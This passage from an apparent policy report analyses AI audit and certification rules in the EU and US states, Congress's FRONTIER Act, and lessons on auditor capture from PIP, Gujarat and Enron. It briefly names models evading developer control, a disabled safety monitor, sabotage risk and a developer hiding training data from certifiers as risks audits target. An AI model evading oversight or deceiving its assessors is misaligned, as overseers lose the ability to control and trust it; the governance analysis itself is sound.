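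Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026. The others were still in development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't harmonised under the Act.

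EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so complying with it can't show that a face-recognition system meets the Act's separate requirements for data, accuracy and robustness. Unless standards or common specifications for those requirements appear by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

Some makers of AI products will face the same problem. The 2026 law confirms that putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. If product law lets a maker assess its own product by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, but only if it also follows standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

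The standards will therefore determine how many companies can avoid an outside assessment, so it is important to know who writes them. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how they are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Too few notified bodies

To make a certifier a notified body, a national authority must verify and designate it, then inform the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Many countries were slow to set up that authority. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had made some progress, and six had designated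 none.

Team-NB, the medical-device certifiers' association, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from quicker designation, but national governments' slow progress supports the warning.

The 2026 law is meant to speed up the process. A certifier can file a single application to work under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law allows it. Certifiers that already assess products may also assess the AI in them without waiting for a new designation, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence against certain requirements of the AI Act. These certifiers must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

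It is therefore hard to say how many notified bodies Europe has for AI. About 50 were designated for medical devices in 2025, but not all of them will have the necessary AI expertise, and a list of only those designated under the AI Act would leave out those working under the temporary rule. Designation will also be limited to particular technologies. The law has separate codes for AI that processes structured data, text or images, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as agents. A certifier qualified to assess a model that reads X-rays may not be allowed to assess a medical chatbot.

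### No certificate for general-purpose models

The models behind the best-known chatbots don't need a conformity assessment, so no notified body certifies them before release. The AI Act regulates them separately, as general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

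The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. It instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how to meet their duties. The European Parliament notes that following the Code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the independent evaluation in two cases. The first is if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The second is if the company searched early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and found none. The company must then allow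 for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer could easily exploit it by offering so little time or access that every serious evaluator declines, then reporting that it found nobody suitable. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms offered and the evaluators' reasons for refusing.

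DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires companies to assign internal responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. This resembles the three lines of defence at a bank, with a board above them.

If a developer uses its own general-purpose model to build a high-risk emotion-recognition system that needs outside assessment, the 2026 law makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays, but loses the free choice of certifier that Annex VII normally allows. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors when it supervises such systems.

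### The PIP breast implants

The medical device industry offers an example of how certification can fail even when notified bodies follow the rules. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to around 300,000 women worldwide. It had told its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, that it filled them with an approved medical silicone gel, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for implants.

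TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and reviewed the implant's design documents. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide containers of industrial gel and prepare false records. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records, and the rules at the time did not generally require it to. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. A court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

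One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to do its job if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of when a patient could claim damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. In a 2020 case, the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had breached its duties.

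French courts were harder on the certifier. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making, which anyone who compared purchases with production could have noticed. The German and French courts disagreed less about the law than about whether a careful auditor would have seen a warning sign.

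An AI developer could deceive its notified body in the same way, by showing it a clean dataset while training the model on different data. A certifier that only reviewed the documents would probably miss this, but one that compared the amount of data with the developer's storage and computing records might find a discrepancy like the one in PIP's gel purchases.

After the scandal, the EU made medical-device certifiers visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. That rule will apply to AI in many medical devices. For biometric systems, the AI Act requires only "periodic audits" and does not specify how often they must take place or whether any must be unannounced.

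## What audit laws in the United States require

No federal law in the United States requires an outside audit of the models behind chatbots, and the EU doesn't require a certificate for them. Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors rather than developers, Virginia has ordered a study, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of these states.

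### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit requirement begins a year later and applies to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

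Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich company can't avoid the audit by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that spent $3 billion of investors' money on a very capable model but earned only $100 million from it would not need an audit.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to thousands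 of patients in separate conversations.

From 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only inside the company. Covering internal use is important because the Hugging Face incident mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

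The developer must also hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes large after 2028 gets 90 days before this duty begins. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules prohibit the most direct kinds of bribery, but the auditor still has a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year. The Act doesn't expressly prohibit a firm from auditing a framework that it helped write. It requires only that the report disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and explain how the firm manages them.

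Auditors don't need a licence. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and they must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer hires the auditor, so it first judges whether a firm meets these requirements.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and read documents on its premises, bar the auditor from taking copies away, and restrict note-taking.

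Each of these limits is reasonable for some documents, since a stolen description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker get around them. But the limits together could make a thorough audit very slow. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a threshold in one document with a test result in another, or to show a colleague how a conclusion follows from the evidence. The Act doesn't require the developer to choose the least restrictive measure that would work.

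The right to "materials" may also be too narrow. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself, so a developer could argue that it only has to give the auditor documents. In the hypothetical audit of a monitoring system, documents alone would not have shown that a research team had switched the monitor off. An auditor could reply that judging whether a company follows its framework requires talking to the people who are supposed to follow it, but the Act does not settle the dispute.

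### Compliance rather than safety

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. It must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. To help readers judge the audit, the report must state who worked on it, what methods they used, and what kinds of information they saw, and the lead auditor must sign it.

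The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on whether a model is safe. The Act requires a developer to have thresholds but doesn't set them. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards once a model completes 60% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, while another sets its threshold at 20%. Both train models that complete 50%. The first developer releases its model without the safeguards and gets a clean report. The second adds four of its five promised safeguards before release but is late with the fifth, so its auditor reports a deviation, even though the second model is probably safer than the first.

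A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less. Publication limits this somewhat, because customers and rivals can see that one company's threshold is three times as high as another's. Lawmakers also had a practical reason to start with compliance. An auditor can check whether a company kept a written promise with ordinary methods such as sampling records and interviewing staff, but has no agreed way to decide how much catastrophic risk is too much.

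The audit might go further because the section that the auditor checks also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model can't help with serious cyberattacks, an auditor could read the Act as requiring some check of that claim. A cautious auditor might instead treat such claims as outside the job, especially since the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The first few audits will probably settle which reading becomes normal.

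### A redacted report and modest penalties

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer may redact information only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report until five years after the model leaves service.

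The official who enforces the Act normally sees only what the developer chose not to redact. The auditor has no right to object to a redaction and no duty to send the state a copy directly. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to get one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. A state official with a security clearance could read most of the redacted material with little danger to anyone, and it is hard to see why a regulator should know less than a private firm the developer hired.

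Reports from developers' employees are a partial remedy. The Act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the agency or the attorney general. An employee who knows that the developer cut a serious finding from the report could tell the state what to ask for.

A developer that skips the audit, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue, and the Act doesn't let the state block a model's release because of a bad audit. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest audit at their second level of assurance costs about the same, so a serious audit would cost a developer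 about as much as the first penalty, or more. The bad publicity would probably cost more than the penalty.

### California regulates the auditors

California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405. Neither law requires any developer to be audited.

SB 813 sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. These must cover what applicants submit, which criteria they must meet and when the agency can suspend or remove an IVO. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

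An applicant must describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The criteria must at least cover the applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge market rates, but, as in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result. Designated IVOs will report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. Illinois has no such oversight of its auditors.

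The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still hire an IVO to impress customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards identified under SB 813 will be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An early version of the bill offered developers a much stronger reward for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That would have given developers a good reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The final version removes most of that danger and much of the incentive. The legislature also dropped the dedicated AI standards commission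 described in a July analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

AB 1405 covers audits that other California laws require or may later require. The agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by supplying information such as their services, accreditations, standards and operating procedures. They don't have to pass an examination, and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse them.

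The conduct rules are more demanding than registration itself:

- Auditors may not examine their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The report must describe what the auditor failed to assess and any important gaps in the access or evidence the client provided.
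- Firms must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

The duty to describe gaps is especially useful because AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access. A developer can refuse to hand over a document, but the report has to mention the refusal if it matters. However, the report goes only to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

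An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer days later. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on reports and independence instead of the law's. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board.

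Illinois requires frontier developers to have audits but doesn't register or supervise the auditors. California will supervise auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list the California laws under which they work, so it probably won't cover an audit required by Illinois, even if the auditor and the developer both have their offices in San Francisco.

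### Virginia orders a study

Virginia's HB 797 originally proposed licensing IVOs through the state's technology agency, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine the risks from AI in the state, whether anyone can measure them, which standards exist, what other states do and how much a scheme would cost. If the commission recommends a scheme, it must also consider whether a state agency could license the assessors. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

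The votes of 84–14 and 40–0 were for a study, so they are weak evidence of support for licensing, although Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs, cited them as a sign of growing consensus. The legislature budgeted $25,000 for the study (*Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), about a twelfth of the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for one limited audit of a frontier developer.

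### The White House accord

The companies' September accord with the White House will bring in auditors sooner than any of these laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord was signed on 29 September and that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The six signatories promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors at each company would oversee the findings and the company's response to them.

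Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the voluntary accord's terms as "police yourselves". That is slightly unfair, since the auditors are outsiders, but the companies do choose them. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore keep its promise either by letting a technical team examine its systems for six months or by paying a consultant to read its policies for a week.

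If the companies meet the end-of-December deadline Stan reported, they will have a year's practice before the Illinois requirement begins. By then, they may also have settled on habits, such as a narrow scope or a long list of redactions, that become the "best practices" Illinois tells auditors to follow.

### What Congress is considering

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains two separate checks. Its annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, often word for word. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because it counts spending, it would cover well-funded start-ups that the Illinois requirement leaves out.

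The other check would apply only to very large frontier developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A federally licensed IVO would have to assess them continuously and judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first.

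To assess adequacy, the IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This could be extremely difficult. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has some chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model fails. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes. Auditors have no established method for telling those two probabilities apart, so two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

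The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. To protect itself, an IVO might list every conceivable weakness, which would make its reports less useful. Still, this is the only measure discussed here that would penalize an assessor for approving a dangerous model.

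The bill would also fix some weaknesses in the Illinois Act. It would guarantee the auditor timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. A developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. However, the clauses on compliance audits still refer to giving the government a redacted report, and Congress would need to resolve that inconsistency. Penalties would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million.

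CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill was still before Congress at the time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier and broader proposal, was a discussion draft in June. One part covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

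| Measure | Status | Who would need an audit or assessment | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody | Risks of a system, if a company hires an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by January 2029 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with other California laws |
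| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study due November 2026 | Nobody | Not applicable |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress in September 2026 | Large and very large frontier developers | Compliance for both groups; adequacy of safeguards for the very large |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

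If Congress passes an audit requirement, companies may not need two audits. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, if the federal version requires audits that are at least roughly as strict. The accord is unlikely to qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

### New York City's experience

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, so its record is better evidence than predictions about Illinois. The city's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation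 and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides the selection rate for one group by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold for possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it.

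In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Under New York City's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide this for themselves and don't have to explain their decision. The researchers therefore could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because a missing report could mean that the employer used no such tool, used one in a way the law doesn't cover, or ignored the law.

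Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool and not published the audit. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring software treats people across the city.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Waiting for complaints was a weak strategy, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. When the Comptroller's auditors tested the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the test calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible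 violations among the same 32.

Illinois avoids the worst of these problems. A company can't easily deny that it earned more than $500 million or trained one of the world's most capable models. From January 2027, each large frontier developer that operates in Illinois must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. There are so few of these companies that an official could check in an afternoon whether each one has published an audit.

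Employers in New York decide whether the law applies to them. Frontier developers in Illinois will instead have discretion over what their frameworks promise and what to redact from the reports. Because an official can count published reports without learning much from them, the attorney general will need staff who can recognise a weak framework or a suspicious redaction and ask about it to avoid repeating New York's mistake.

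### Whether audit laws have come too early

The most common objection to these laws is that there is no agreed standard yet for a good AI audit. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a committee hearing, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists other industry associations among the bill's opponents.

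These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but their objection is sound, and the wording of the laws partly supports it. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Illinois Act requires generally accepted auditing standards without naming any. Accountants already use general standards for gathering evidence, but those standards don't specify how many simulated attacks are enough to test a safeguard.

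At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits with financial ones and said businesses could not work without audited accounts. Supporters can also argue that requiring audits by law creates the standards, since few firms will train auditors or agree on methods until companies have to buy audits.

The history of accounting gives this argument some support. In the 1930s, new securities laws led to mandatory independent audits for companies listed on American stock exchanges, before the profession had formally adopted general auditing standards. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with a respected auditor, had made up much of its inventory. The auditor had never visited the warehouses, and normal practice hadn't required it to. Accountants then made such visits routine, and in 1948 they adopted generally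 accepted standards.

However, American states had licensed accountants since 1896, so the securities laws improved a profession that already existed. AI auditing has to develop its practitioners and its standards at the same time. The McKesson case also shows that early mandatory audits can miss a large fraud, and the catastrophes that Illinois is trying to prevent would be much worse than investors' losses.

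New York City's experience suggests that a precise standard isn't enough on its own. The city told auditors exactly which ratio to calculate, but few employers in the study published it. The law's main problems were unclear scope and weak enforcement, and waiting for better standards wouldn't have fixed them.

On balance, the objection is a good reason to introduce audits in stages and make auditors describe their limits, but it doesn't do much to justify having no audits. The FRONTIER Act handles the staging quite well. Its compliance audits would start within a year of the law passing, while the harder assessments of adequacy would start only a year after the government had licensed an IVO with the capacity to do them. Illinois could borrow California's rule that auditors must disclose important gaps in their evidence, so that readers would at least know how immature the first audits were.

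The government could also assess models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from nothing. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. The same proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if the Center missed its deadline. A public assessor wouldn't depend on developers for fees, but it would need enough staff and equipment to finish before each launch.

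## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The Illinois law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developers they audit. But each developer chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the next year, so the auditor may still be lenient. This is called capture, which means that someone who should judge a company comes to serve its interests instead, often without noticing.

### How a client captures its auditor

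Suppose an audit firm has 30 staff and three clients that each pay $1 million a year. The firm discovers that one client has been ignoring its own safety rules. If it reports this and the client leaves, it loses a third of its income and may have to dismiss ten people. The client doesn't need to threaten anyone, because everybody at the firm knows what losing the client would mean. Capture can happen even when auditors are honest. If developers prefer firms known for lenient reports, those firms grow and the strict ones shrink.

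Accountants limit this dependence by capping the share of a firm's fees from any one client. Brundage and colleagues give 10% or 15% as the typical benchmark, far below the 33% in the example. They suspect that AI auditors will need either a higher cap or customers outside frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays an evaluator affects its judgment. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

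An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access, and may not get to see the next model if it publishes harsh findings. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident took no payment from OpenAI but relied on it for data and computing credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of dependence in 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This is partly because the study counted an evaluator as independent only if it could carry on without a supplier's approval. The study shows that these evaluators were exposed to pressure, but it does not show whether they gave in to it.

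Consulting makes the problem worse, because an auditor hoping to sell a client $5 million of advice has more to lose than a $1 million audit fee. An auditor hoping for a job with the client also has more to lose, and California's law allows them to take one as soon as the audit is over. Brundage and colleagues support cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between auditing a company and working for it, in either order, but worry that long ones would exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the client and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

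### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor capture comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution board had too few inspectors for the roughly 20,000 plants it oversaw, so in 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the board.

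Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the scheme's other rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

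Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, put 233 of them under new rules at random and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for honest work and a small profit.
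- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

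| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and firms doing so reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the scheme hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. Many of Gujarat's auditors could report honestly once it paid to do so, which is encouraging because some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial at all.

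The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Capping extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

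The share of readings within the limits barely changed either, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Better audits changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. It usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so to plants just over a limit.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues applied the new rules as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the effect of each part to depend on the others. For example, an auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and plants could still look for a lenient firm if there were back-checks but no random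 assignment.

The evidence about the accuracy bonus is somewhat better, because the bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began at plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. However, the bonus began for all auditors under the new rules at once, so the researchers could only compare one year with the next, and something else could have changed at the same time.

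Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. By 2019 it was still reviewing audit reports itself rather than sending experts to repeat the measurements. The experiment didn't test that combination, so its 80% figure may not apply there. Two other states considered the reform, but neither adopted it.

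### Five developers instead of 473 plants

The market for frontier AI audits would be very different from Gujarat's, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants in the same way. AI evaluators are few and specialised. Brundage and colleagues describe Apollo as focusing on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a purely random choice could assign SecureBio to test a model for deception. An administrator could choose at random among qualified teams, but for some subjects there may be only one.

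Frequent reassignment would also waste what an auditor has learned about a developer. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, while a pollution auditor needs about a day per visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings, such as when a financial auditor must learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to auditing AI developers.

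Back-checks would work for only some AI audits. A second team could easily repeat a test of how many violations a monitor catches, and a large difference between the two results would need explaining. But if one team calls the risk of sabotage "very low" and another calls it "moderate", no measurement can show which is right. Five audits a year are also too few to reveal a suspicious pattern like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's limits.

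Still, a small market has some advantages. Repeating one audit in five would mean one extra audit a year, which is affordable for companies of this size. Auditors may also have more to lose from a scandal when everyone knows their names. The experiment is good evidence that choice, payment and checking together affect what auditors report, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect would be in AI.

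### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Having a well-known auditor didn't protect investors in Enron, a Houston energy company. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

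In February 2001 senior Andersen staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given its aggressive accounting. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Weeks later, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen removed him from Enron matters. That November, Enron admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million over about four years, and it went bankrupt in December.

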